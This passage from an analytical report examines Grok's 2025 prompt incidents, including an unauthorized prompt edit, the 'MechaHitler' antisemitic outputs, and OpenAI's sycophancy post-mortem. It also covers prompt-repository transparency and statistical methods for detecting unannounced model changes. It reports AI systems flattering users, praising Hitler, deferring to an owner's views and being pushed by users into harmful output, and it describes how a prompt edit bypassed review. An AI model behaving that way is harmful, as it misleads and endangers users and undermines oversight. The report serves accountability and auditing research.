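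Other observers thought the edit looked like routine work done badly. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist who had posted a dog photograph and received a reply from Grok about South Africa, told the Associated Press that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. She based this on how consistently Grok repeated nearly identical points. The investor Paul Graham wrote that it looked like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". Neither claimed that managers knew of the edit. If managers did tolerate it, they may have objected only when it malfunctioned in public. Mowshowitz came close to saying this about the February incident when he described the employee's mistake as "getting caught".

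xAI's records could separate these readings. If one person acted alone, the access log should show that person's account editing the prompt with no request behind it, and personnel files should show some consequence. An order from above would probably have left a message, a call or a meeting shortly before 3:15 a.m., and the person who typed the text might have kept their job. If managers tolerated such edits, the version history should contain earlier ones, made the same way, that nobody had questioned. The exact removal time would help as well. If someone had removed the text before complaints spread, that would suggest colleagues had objected to the edit itself, while removal only after the outcry would fit any of the readings.

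Based on the public evidence, the change seems more likely to have been an attempt to bring Grok closer to Musk's stated views than sabotage or a random experiment, mainly because of the exchange about the crosses the day before. It is not known whether Musk asked for it.

### How OpenAI explained a failure of its own

When Altman mocked xAI's silence, OpenAI had recently published a detailed account of its own failure. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

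OpenAI gave a day-by-day timeline. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also gave what it called an early assessment of the cause. During part of its training, a model learns from reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

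After a review, OpenAI explained which checks it had run on the sycophantic update and why they had not stopped it. The update did well in automated tests, but these did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and wrote that this "was the wrong call". It admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

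OpenAI's first account was less thorough, and Simon Willison had criticized it as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) wrote that the longer version reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, the review engineers write after a system fails. That version came eight days after the release began, and xAI's statement came after two, so holding xAI to the same standard is a little unfair. OpenAI's account was also easier to write, because the company had approved the update through its normal process and had no culprit to protect or accuse.

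OpenAI's longer account also has gaps. OpenAI did not quote its emergency prompt edit, count the affected conversations or invite anyone outside the company to check its findings. But it did explain why the change was made, how it was reviewed, how long it lasted and how it was detected, without naming any employee. xAI could also have said, without naming anyone, when the May change was removed, how it bypassed review, what text was inserted and roughly how many replies were affected.

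### November 2025: Musk blames the users

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Grok rated him a better movie star than Tom Cruise and a better communist than Joseph Stalin. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that when users disputed one of its claims, Grok replied that Musk had trained in judo, karate, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and "no-rules street fighting".

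Musk answered on 20 November that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model produces something its developers tried to prevent. Musk attributed the problem to people outside the company, whereas Babuschkin had blamed a colleague. If Musk was right, nobody at xAI had changed anything, so the company had no edit or failed review to explain.

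Many of the questions were open-ended, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius*, and Engadget noted that Musk never explained how such simple questions could be adversarial. Some users were surely baiting the bot once the first examples had spread, since a question that compares Musk with Stalin invites an absurd answer. But Musk's account doesn't explain why the answers all favored him, because a bot that users can push into saying anything should be as easy to push into insulting him.

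A researcher could have tested the explanation by asking Grok the same questions but replacing Musk's name with another famous person's. Equal flattery for everyone would suggest that the wording of the questions was the cause, while flattery for Musk alone would suggest that the cause was the model, its prompt or the posts it had retrieved. Engadget reported that xAI seemed to have reduced the praise and was deleting the more embarrassing posts. If xAI did reduce the praise, it was able to change something on its side that affected Grok's answers, which is hard to reconcile with blaming only users.

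### Whether the promised checks and monitoring exist

The monitoring team's first test came less than two months after xAI promised it. According to the account Willison reproduced, the faulty update of July 2025 went live late at night and ran for 16 hours, and xAI "observed undesired responses" the next morning. A team working through the night might have noticed sooner, although the worst replies may not have begun until morning. By xAI's account, staff investigated for several hours while the bot kept replying, so any such team either lacked the authority to switch it off or hesitated to use that authority.

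Reports suggest that few people at xAI worked on safety. The Biggish's *xAI's 2-3 person safety team enabled Grok's deepfake crisis, governments respond* puts the number at two or three for most of 2025, a second-hand figure it attributes to the Washington Post. People outside the safety team may also have monitored Grok's replies. The Verge Today reports that around the end of July 2025 an xAI employee advertised for safety staff on X and said the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers.

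In February 2026, after a wave of departures, a former employee told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", a remark repeated in MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) also reports a former employee's claim that Musk was "actively" working to make Grok "more unhinged". The criticism appears again in a machine-written summary, OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026). MEXC and Ha both rely on two people who spoke to The Verge, and the OECD entry probably draws on the same interviews, so these accounts should not be counted as separate confirmations. At least one of the two people had left before the February departures and may not have known xAI's safety arrangements at the time.

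Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) reports tests by a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its testers tried the mobile app, the website and the @grok account, and in January 2026 they rated the risk "unacceptable", citing "failing content moderation" among other faults. The tests are direct evidence of results, but they can't show whether xAI had no team, had an ineffective one, or was content to let the material through.

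xAI has since described some monitoring. In a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Chuck Grassley, Fernández (2026), who headed the company's government affairs in the Americas, listed "proactive monitoring of public interactions with Grok" among its investments. He was writing about child exploitation, so the remark may not extend to political content. The company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2026), in effect since 30 June, is broader. It lists alerts from internal tools, reports by employees and "monitoring and alerting of public comments from the X platform" as ways to discover serious incidents. If xAI does all this, it now watches for the kind of complaint that exposed both 2025 changes. The framework also provides that after an incident xAI "may" perform a post-mortem, which does not commit it to writing one or to publishing it.

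The promised checks on prompt edits are harder to trace than the monitoring. In its 2026 framework, xAI counts insiders among the threats it must guard against and promises regular access reviews and "least-privilege" rules, which give each person only the access their job requires. If these rules applied to the live prompt, fewer people could repeat the May edit. But the security section is mostly about theft of model weights or personal data, and a company can guard those well and still leave an engineer free to change the prompt.

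xAI's record on a related promise is mixed. In a draft risk framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed that date, as Platformer noted in May, and the finished Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August. A late document is at least visible to outsiders. To learn whether the prompt has a lock, an auditor would have to sit with an xAI engineer, watch them try to change the live text without approval, and see whether the system refused.

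## Evidence from published prompts: the GitHub repository and the July 2025 failure

xAI kept one of its May 2025 promises almost at once. On 16 May it opened the prompt repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, so that anyone could read Grok's instructions. When Grok began praising Hitler in July, people searched the repository for the cause. The lines that xAI later blamed were not in it.

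### What a reader can learn from the repository

By November 2025, xAI had added prompts for Grok 4 and the text it puts before API developers' requests to the files it published in May, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The API text indicates that xAI adds its own text to developers' requests, as the unofficial extraction described earlier suggested. The licence lets anyone copy and reuse the files if they share their own versions on the same terms.

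The files are templates. In the copy that Volcengine reposted, the prompt includes a passage about Grok's memory of earlier conversations only if a switch named "enable_memory" is on. So even if the file matches the one on xAI's servers, a reader can't tell from it exactly what text the model received for a particular user.

When xAI changes the files, it makes a commit, a saved set of edits with a date, a short message and a hash. The hash is a string of letters and digits that software computes from the commit's contents. GitHub shows how the old and new text differ in each commit, so readers can see which sentences were added or removed. Each hash also depends on the previous commit, so if xAI altered an old commit, every later hash would change, and anyone who had kept a copy could notice.

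Commit dates are easier to fake, because the person making the commit can set them. Simon Willison did this openly in April 2026, when he had an AI coding tool turn Anthropic's page of published prompts into files with "fake git commit dates" so that he could browse the changes on GitHub (*54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). Even a genuine date shows only when xAI published the text, which could be days before or after the text went live.

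Nothing public connects the files to the prompt on xAI's servers. Willison described the updates as a "manual process" and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Under the manual process, someone could edit the live prompt without changing the repository. An outsider could find the mismatch only by getting Grok to print its instructions and comparing them with the file, or by noticing behaviour that the file doesn't explain.

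### From "politically incorrect" to "MechaHitler"

Elon Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) that xAI added new lines to the published prompts at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time that Sunday. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) dated the change to Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI. One of the dates may be wrong, or the live prompt may have changed after the published one.

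The Verge also found that Grok had posted inflammatory replies before Sunday evening. In one, it said that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and that critics linked this to "progressive ideologies" in films. It also blamed Musk's and Trump's cuts to weather services for deaths in the Texas floods that weekend, so not all of its replies were changing in the way Musk wanted.

The much worse replies came on Tuesday 8 July. An X account using the name Cindy Steinberg, which Czopek describes as a troll account, had called children killed in the floods "future fascists". Grok said a woman in a video screenshot was the account's owner and remarked on the surname: "Every damn time, as they say." According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the woman appeared to have no connection with the account, and what seemed to be the same video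 had been on TikTok since 2021.

Grok wrote that the surname was Ashkenazi Jewish and added stereotypes about Jews. One user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

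xAI said the faulty update ran for 16 hours from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, which would put the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific (6 p.m. Eastern) on Tuesday. This matches what outsiders saw. NPR reported that the bot stopped answering in text on Tuesday afternoon and posted only images for a while before those stopped too. Czopek found that around 6 p.m. Eastern the account was calling its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration".

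### xAI's account of the failure

xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. It said that the update had changed a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that handles a request before the model receives it. The new code had unexpectedly brought back "deprecated" instructions, which is a programmer's term for something retired from use but not deleted.

The statement doesn't explain how retired instructions could return, but changing a setting could bring them back. Suppose the program still contains an old routine for assembling the bot's input, with its own instructions, and a newer routine that replaced it. An engineer changes a setting for an unrelated reason, and the program starts calling the old routine again. In code review, a colleague would see the changed setting but not the old instructions, because a comparison of versions shows only the lines that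 differ.

xAI said it then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which instructions had caused the replies. A team doing this might collect a few hundred posts that had drawn hateful answers, run them again with the full instructions, and then repeat the test with one line removed. If the hateful answers mostly disappear, that line is a strong suspect. The team also needs to remove lines in combination, because two instructions may do together what neither does alone.

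Engadget reproduced the three lines that xAI identified. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI said these lines led the bot to set aside its "core values" for the sake of engagement and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

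xAI said that it had removed the old code and reorganized the whole system, and it published a new prompt. This was a better account than the one it gave in May, since it included the duration and some of the text. It did not include the rest of the old instructions, the number of replies affected or any results from the ablations. Outsiders could therefore not repeat the tests. A researcher could add the three lines to the published prompt and try them on the model through the API, but would still be guessing at everything else the bot had received.

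By xAI's account, the July incident was a process failure in which an ordinary update had an unintended effect. xAI did not accuse anyone of avoiding review. If the update went through the usual approval, it was an authorized change that gave the model the wrong text. But xAI never said who reviewed the update, so someone may have skipped a step.

### Whether the repository contained the blamed lines

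After reading the explanation, Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and found that it had never been there. In an update to an earlier post, he wrote that the prompts xAI blamed were a different set from those it had put on GitHub. Someone reading the repository while the blamed prompts were live would not have seen them.

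That reader would have seen the line about politically incorrect claims, which looked like an obvious explanation. On 10 July Willison had named it, together with the instruction on media bias, as his "best guess" at the cause. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* came to a similar conclusion and credited the published prompts with letting outsiders follow the changes. On 8 July Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, noticed that xAI had deleted the line. He suggested that the line may have turned Grok into "Nazi 4Chan", according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*, a news report updated the same day.

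If xAI's account is correct, the repository led careful readers to suspect the wrong sentence. They could correct the mistake only because xAI then quoted the lines it blamed. If the company had said only that it had "fixed the prompt", the deletion on GitHub would have seemed to confirm their guess.

The prompt file xAI published may have been accurate despite the mismatch. The old instructions came from code upstream of the bot, and xAI said they affected how it "interpreted X users' posts". That code may have added them to the input separately, for example with the analysis of the post that fills one of the template's slots. The published file could then have matched the live file word for word while the model received three extra sentences. The automatic updates Willison proposed would have caught a difference between the files, but not instructions added separately.

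### Objections to xAI's explanation

The 7 July update can't explain everything Grok wrote that week, because the reply about Jewish studio executives appeared more than a day earlier. The "politically incorrect" line that xAI published on Sunday may have produced that reply, if the company had put it into the live prompt before adding it to GitHub. In its statement, as quoted in the press, xAI blamed the retired instructions and did not discuss the new ones. But it deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, during the crisis, so someone there probably suspected it.

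Other critics doubted that a prompt alone could produce such replies. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, since a small edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If it did so with Grok, he argued, xAI had been much looser about safety when it built the model. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that relying on one prompt line to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. He thought a change in training was a more likely cause.

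Both men were speaking before xAI published its explanation, and Messing was discussing the deleted line on GitHub. An instruction to copy a thread's tone is a more plausible cause than that line, because many of the threads were already hateful. But Bicking's point still holds. Ablations can show which sentence set off the behaviour in Grok, but not why Grok reacted to it that way. Another model might have matched a user's sarcasm and still refused to recommend Hitler. So when xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", it was right about what had changed on 7 July but probably wrong if it meant that the model's training made no difference. Someone could test this by giving the same lines and threads to several companies' models.

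The published prompts could not have settled the question about training. According to CBS News, a Business Insider investigation found that xAI had told the people rating Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Such ratings influence the model's weights but do not appear in a prompt file. The American Prospect (2025) reported that some experts thought Musk was almost certainly changing the fine-tuning, the system prompt or both to make Grok more right-wing.

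On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which put much of the blame on users. He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work, so this explanation is close to the company's.

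The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to match each user's tone would make a bot easier to manipulate. The question about historical figures certainly invited such a response. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and Messing thought manipulation explained only part of what happened. Musk's first explanation also omits the company's own update, which users had no part in.

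### The prompt edits of July

xAI edited the published prompts at least five times within ten days. The table includes changes to both the @grok bot's file and the files for Grok 4, the model xAI released on 9 July.

| Date | Edit | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Added the lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims | Musk's complaints about "legacy media" |
| 8 or 9 July | Deleted the line on politically incorrect claims from the bot's prompt | The antisemitic replies |
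| 12 July | Added a new permission to be politically incorrect if the answer is well substantiated | xAI's apology |
| By 13 July | Added a note that Grok should not base its preferences on Musk's public statements | Reports that Grok 4 searched for his posts |
| 15 July | Removed the new permission and a line on "dry humor"; told Grok to rely on independent analysis | Continued criticism of Grok 4 |
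| About 15 July | Told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity | Grok 4 giving "MechaHitler" as its surname |

The American press reported the deletion on 8 July, while Neumann and colleagues, who work in Germany, date the commit to 9 July. Time zones may explain the whole difference, since it was already 9 July in Germany by late afternoon on 8 July in New York.

On 12 July, xAI added a sentence allowing Grok to be politically incorrect, which is odd because it had just apologized for an instruction about offending the politically correct. Perhaps xAI had concluded from its ablations that the tone-matching lines caused most of the problem. The prompt also contained the sentence "You never parrot the crap from context", which looks like an attempt to stop the bot from echoing a thread. xAI deleted that sentence, which was in the same line as the reference to dry humour,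 on 15 July. It also removed the permission to be politically incorrect, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, but the instruction to assume media bias stayed.

These edits affected Grok's political answers as well as its tone. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July they had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions in a New York Times test.

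Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions had a different kind of cause, since the published prompt told it only to find sources representing all sides. Willison thought the model looked for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. The wording of the question also mattered. The Decoder reported that "Who do you support" led to a search for Musk's posts, while "Who should one support" produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

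xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, which Willison (2025) reproduced. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, remembered that xAI had made it, and looked up what the company or Musk had said. The surname problem also began with a search. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it looked online and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which the bot had created only days before.

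In a note in the prompt file, visible by 13 July, a developer admitted that searching for Musk's views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Readers could tell from this that xAI regarded its prompt edits as a temporary remedy, but they could not use the repository to check whether the permanent fix ever arrived, because retraining the model does not change the prompt files.

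### The repository in late 2026

xAI edited the prompts less often after July. A copy of its list of GitHub repositories from autumn 2025 dates the last update to the prompts to 2 September. The same list shows an update to another project on 24 October, so the prompts had gone at least seven weeks without a change. A copy from September 2026 dates their last update to 18 November 2025, almost ten months earlier, although xAI had updated three other projects on 10 September 2026. The number of open issues, where the public can post questions and complaints about the prompts, had risen from 46 to 66 between the two copies.

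A reader could easily miss this. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's directory page *grok-prompts* described the repository as "actively updated" but, further down, listed the last commit as six months old.

xAI has very likely changed the live prompts since November 2025. The company has released newer models, and *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of prompts that users have extracted, includes text from Grok 4.2. Musk's claim that users had manipulated Grok into praising him came two days after the last update. If xAI reduced the praise by editing the prompt after that update, it never published the edit. It may instead have retrained the model or changed its search results, leaving no prompt edit to publish.

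The published files were incomplete even when they were current. Neither SourcePulse nor the Future of Life Institute lists prompts for the personas that 404 Media found in Grok's app and website. Yet the institute wrote in November 2025 that xAI "regularly releases the full text" of the prompts used across its products. Anyone who relied on that sentence would think the published text was complete in July, but it lacked the lines xAI blamed for that month's failure.

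In May 2025, The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* that it could find only two major AI companies with public system prompts, xAI and Anthropic. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. He didn't say why he no longer counted xAI, but the age of its files could explain it. Anthropic has published prompts for its website and phone apps since August 2024, with a log of changes. Those prompts don't apply to its API, and Willison found in 2025 that the published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

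The internet researcher Renée DiResta argued in May 2025 that companies should publish their prompts with a record of each version. xAI announced its plan to publish Grok's prompts just before she sent out her newsletter, *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. She added a note that the plan could be a good thing or "transparency theater that ends quickly". The repository was useful in July, when it let outsiders follow real edits within hours, but since the end of 2025 it has been of little use for checking Grok's current instructions.

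### What would prove that a published prompt is the live one

A stronger system would create the record automatically at deployment, so nobody would have to remember to do it afterwards. Each time a server loaded new instructions, software would compute a hash of the complete text and sign it with a cryptographic key so that anyone could verify its source. It would then add the signed hash to a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Outsiders would keep copies of the log. If xAI published the instructions, anyone could hash the published text and check whether the result matched the log.

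A signature would still prove only that xAI had made the statement. The company could sign one text and run another, so an outsider would need access to the servers to check, at times the company doesn't choose, that the text in use matches the log. The check would have to cover every server, because companies often try a new prompt on a small share of users first. It would also have to cover all the instructions that reach the model, including any that code adds outside the main file. Users' posts could stay out of the record to protect their privacy.

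With such a log, outsiders could have read the exact words of the May edit and seen when someone added and removed them. They would have found the three retired lines on the night of 7 July, provided the hash covered the assembled instructions. They would not have known whether anyone had approved either change unless the log linked each entry to its review record.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks only that companies include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to the Future of Life Institute. A regulator with such a report would know what the prompt was when the company wrote the report, but could easily miss an edit like the one in May, which was gone within a day or so.

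Even a perfect record of the instructions would not have explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts. That behaviour came from the model's weights and its search tool, and the prompt had never mentioned it. xAI could also change which posts the search returns, or retrain the model to avoid a subject, and the hashes in the log would still match.

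## Evidence from outside tests: detecting changes no one has announced

An outsider can look for changes that don't appear in xAI's published prompts by repeatedly asking Grok the same questions and saving the replies, without waiting for it to write something outrageous. The best-known test of Grok's answers, done by the New York Times in September 2025, measured only the effects of prompts that xAI had already published.

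### The New York Times test

The Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder reported that the Times put them to Grok through the API, under system prompts that xAI had used earlier. The questions were asked repeatedly, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, and WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, put the total at "thousands of answers". A total of 2,000 would be only about 49 answers per question, divided among the prompts.

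Some answers changed completely. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok did not answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", but under the prompt of 6 July it answered that the data suggested the left had been. With the 8 July version, it described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", and with the 11 July version it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

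The overall shift is less clear. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder wrote only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which could be true even if its answers had moved to the right.

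The count alone, 21 questions moving right and 14 moving left, is poor evidence of a general move to the right, because coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The reversed answers are better evidence that the prompts had an effect, as is the fact that economic and social questions moved in opposite directions.

The reporters chose the prompt themselves, so as long as the model and the questions stayed the same, any difference beyond random variation came from the prompt. They also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include the public bot's instructions. This version gave more neutral answers, closer to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. The test suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant, but it is weaker evidence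 about what xAI intended, since the company presumably didn't want a third of the answers to move left.

The Times could replay only the prompts it had, so it could not test the 14 May edit or the full set of July's retired instructions. If xAI had changed the model but not the prompt, running old prompts on a single model would not have revealed the change.

### Asking the same questions on two dates

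To find an unannounced change, a tester has to question the live system at different times and decide whether the answers differ by more than chance. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot four times on Monday and four times on Friday whether a city has banned gas stoves. All four answers confirm the ban on Monday, and none does on Friday. The system may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

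If nothing changed between Monday and Friday, the day attached to each answer is an arbitrary label, and the tester can shuffle the labels. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight answers to label Monday, and only two of them put all four confirmations on the same day. The p-value is the share of labellings that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, here 2/70, or about 0.03. If instead three answers had confirmed the ban on Monday and one on Friday, 34 of the 70 labellings would produce a difference at least that large. The p-value would be 0.49, and the tester would have no reason to suspect a change.

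With more answers, there are too many labellings to list, so a computer tries a few thousand random ones. If the test includes several questions, the computer shuffles the answers to each question separately, so it never swaps an answer about stoves with one about baseball.

Real answers are paragraphs, so the tester also needs a way to measure how far apart two sets of texts are. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two answers are. The squared discrepancy between the answers on the first date, *P*, and those on the second, *Q*, is:

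MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two separate answers from the first date, y and y′ are two from the second, and E is the average over all such pairs. The tester adds the average similarity within the first set to the average similarity within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets.

For the stove question, *k* could be 1 when two answers give the same verdict and 0 when they don't. If 90% of answers confirm the ban on the first date and 60% on the second, two answers from the first date agree 82% of the time, two from the second agree 52% of the time, and one from each agree 58% of the time. The squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. If the answer rates hadn't changed, it would be zero apart from sampling noise. Shuffling the labels shows how large a value noise alone tends to produce.

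Converting every answer into numbers and comparing the average for each date is simpler, but it can miss a change. If a bot that used to give moderate answers starts alternating between two extremes, its average may stay the same. MMD with a suitable kernel would detect the change, because answers from the second date resemble each other less.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied MMD to commercial language-model APIs in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The models they tested had public weights, so they could compare each API's answers with those from a copy they trusted.

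Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word or symbol. Tracking these lets a tester detect a change with far fewer questions, because a word's probability can fall from 90% to 80% while the model still picks it almost every time. The @grok bot's public replies contain only text, so this method could work only on the API.

### An audit of Grok 4's prompt

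In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) proposed a two-date test to catch companies that steer a chatbot's political or religious answers. They borrowed its statistics from Levin and colleagues, who had designed them to detect whether someone had copied a company's secret system prompt.

For each experiment, the researchers wrote five general questions with GPT-4o's help and collected several answers to each question under each of two system prompts. They used software to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings for each prompt and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Then they repeatedly shuffled each question's answers between the two prompts and recomputed the similarity. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a similarity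 as low as the real one, they counted the result as a detected change.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the changes. In one experiment they added a line to a neutral prompt that gave the model a religious outlook. In another they made the model sympathetic to a politically controversial claim, such as that NASA staged the Moon landing, and told it not to mention this. Some pairs of prompts were identical, so any change detected between them would be a false alarm.

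| Steering added to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o-mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Political controversy | GPT-4o-mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Political controversy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Political controversy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
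| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

For Grok 4, the researchers compared the prompt xAI had published with a version they rewrote by hand. They extended four of its instructions and added a fifth, to prioritize answers in line with "traditional values, individual liberty" and Judeo-Christian ethics. One of the five test questions was about prayer in schools.

The perfect score for Grok is less impressive than it looks, because the test found the same rewritten prompt 37 times, and that prompt was a large change that the questions were well suited to bring out. Broad questions about national pride or religious expression would probably never have triggered a rule as narrow as the February one about Musk and Trump. The controversy experiment is more encouraging, because the test caught nearly every change even though the questions did not mention the controversies. But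 unlike the February rule, those prompts gave the model a new persona, which can affect any answer. Kröger and Barkett had no copy of the May edit to test.

Across all the experiments, the test raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons, or about 2.6%, which is within the 5% it allows. But a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm within two weeks, and would raise about 18 in a year. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem but did not test a correction. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so a year of daily tests would report a change only when the p-value is below about 0.00014. Measuring a p-value that small would take more than 7,000 shuffles, and the tester would need more answers to detect the same change.

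An alarm can also correctly signal a trivial change. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could shift the answers detectably. Someone looking for political slant would find such alarms a nuisance and would have to read the answers to tell which ones mattered. The alarms might be more useful for finding unauthorized changes, since these include even a typo corrected without approval.

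### What 300 clean answers rule out

Some testers look for one kind of bad answer, such as an unprompted paragraph on South Africa. If they find none, they can calculate how common such answers could still be.

If Grok answers badly a fraction *r* of the time, the chance that *n* independent questions all get acceptable answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 questions, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So after 300 acceptable answers and no bad ones, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper limit after *n* acceptable answers is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. By the same reasoning, the Grok result above, with no false alarms in 13 comparisons, is compatible with a false-alarm rate of around 20%.

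A limit of 1% would still allow more than 6,000 bad replies a day from @grok, at the rate of roughly 440 replies a minute estimated earlier for August 2025. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean answers.

The limit also applies only to the kind of question the tester asked and the language it was asked in. Three hundred questions about baseball would have been a good test for the May change but useless for the February rule. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that most prompts to the bot in spring 2025 were not in English, so a test in English that found nothing would leave most of the bot's use untested.

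Sending 300 questions separately does not make them independent. If they are all sent in the same minute, they probably reach the same version of the prompt and draw on much the same search results. Spreading them over a day gives the tester a better chance of encountering a short-lived change. But if only a few questions fall within that change, the rule of three provides almost no reassurance about that period.

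### Testing a bot that xAI keeps changing

Nobody outside xAI has a trusted copy of Grok to compare with the live bot. Testers' only baseline is its earlier answers, which may already contain the fault. Someone who began recording Grok 3's answers while the February rule was in force would have treated the rule's effect as normal and flagged a change when xAI removed it.

Testing through the API is easier than tagging a public bot hundreds of times, but the API model and the public bot can behave very differently. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 through the API whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races and told it to name one candidate. It named the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT both declined to recommend anyone when asked the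 same direct question, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. An API test would have been a poor guide to what most users saw, although Parikh said simple prompts could get recommendations out of the apps too.

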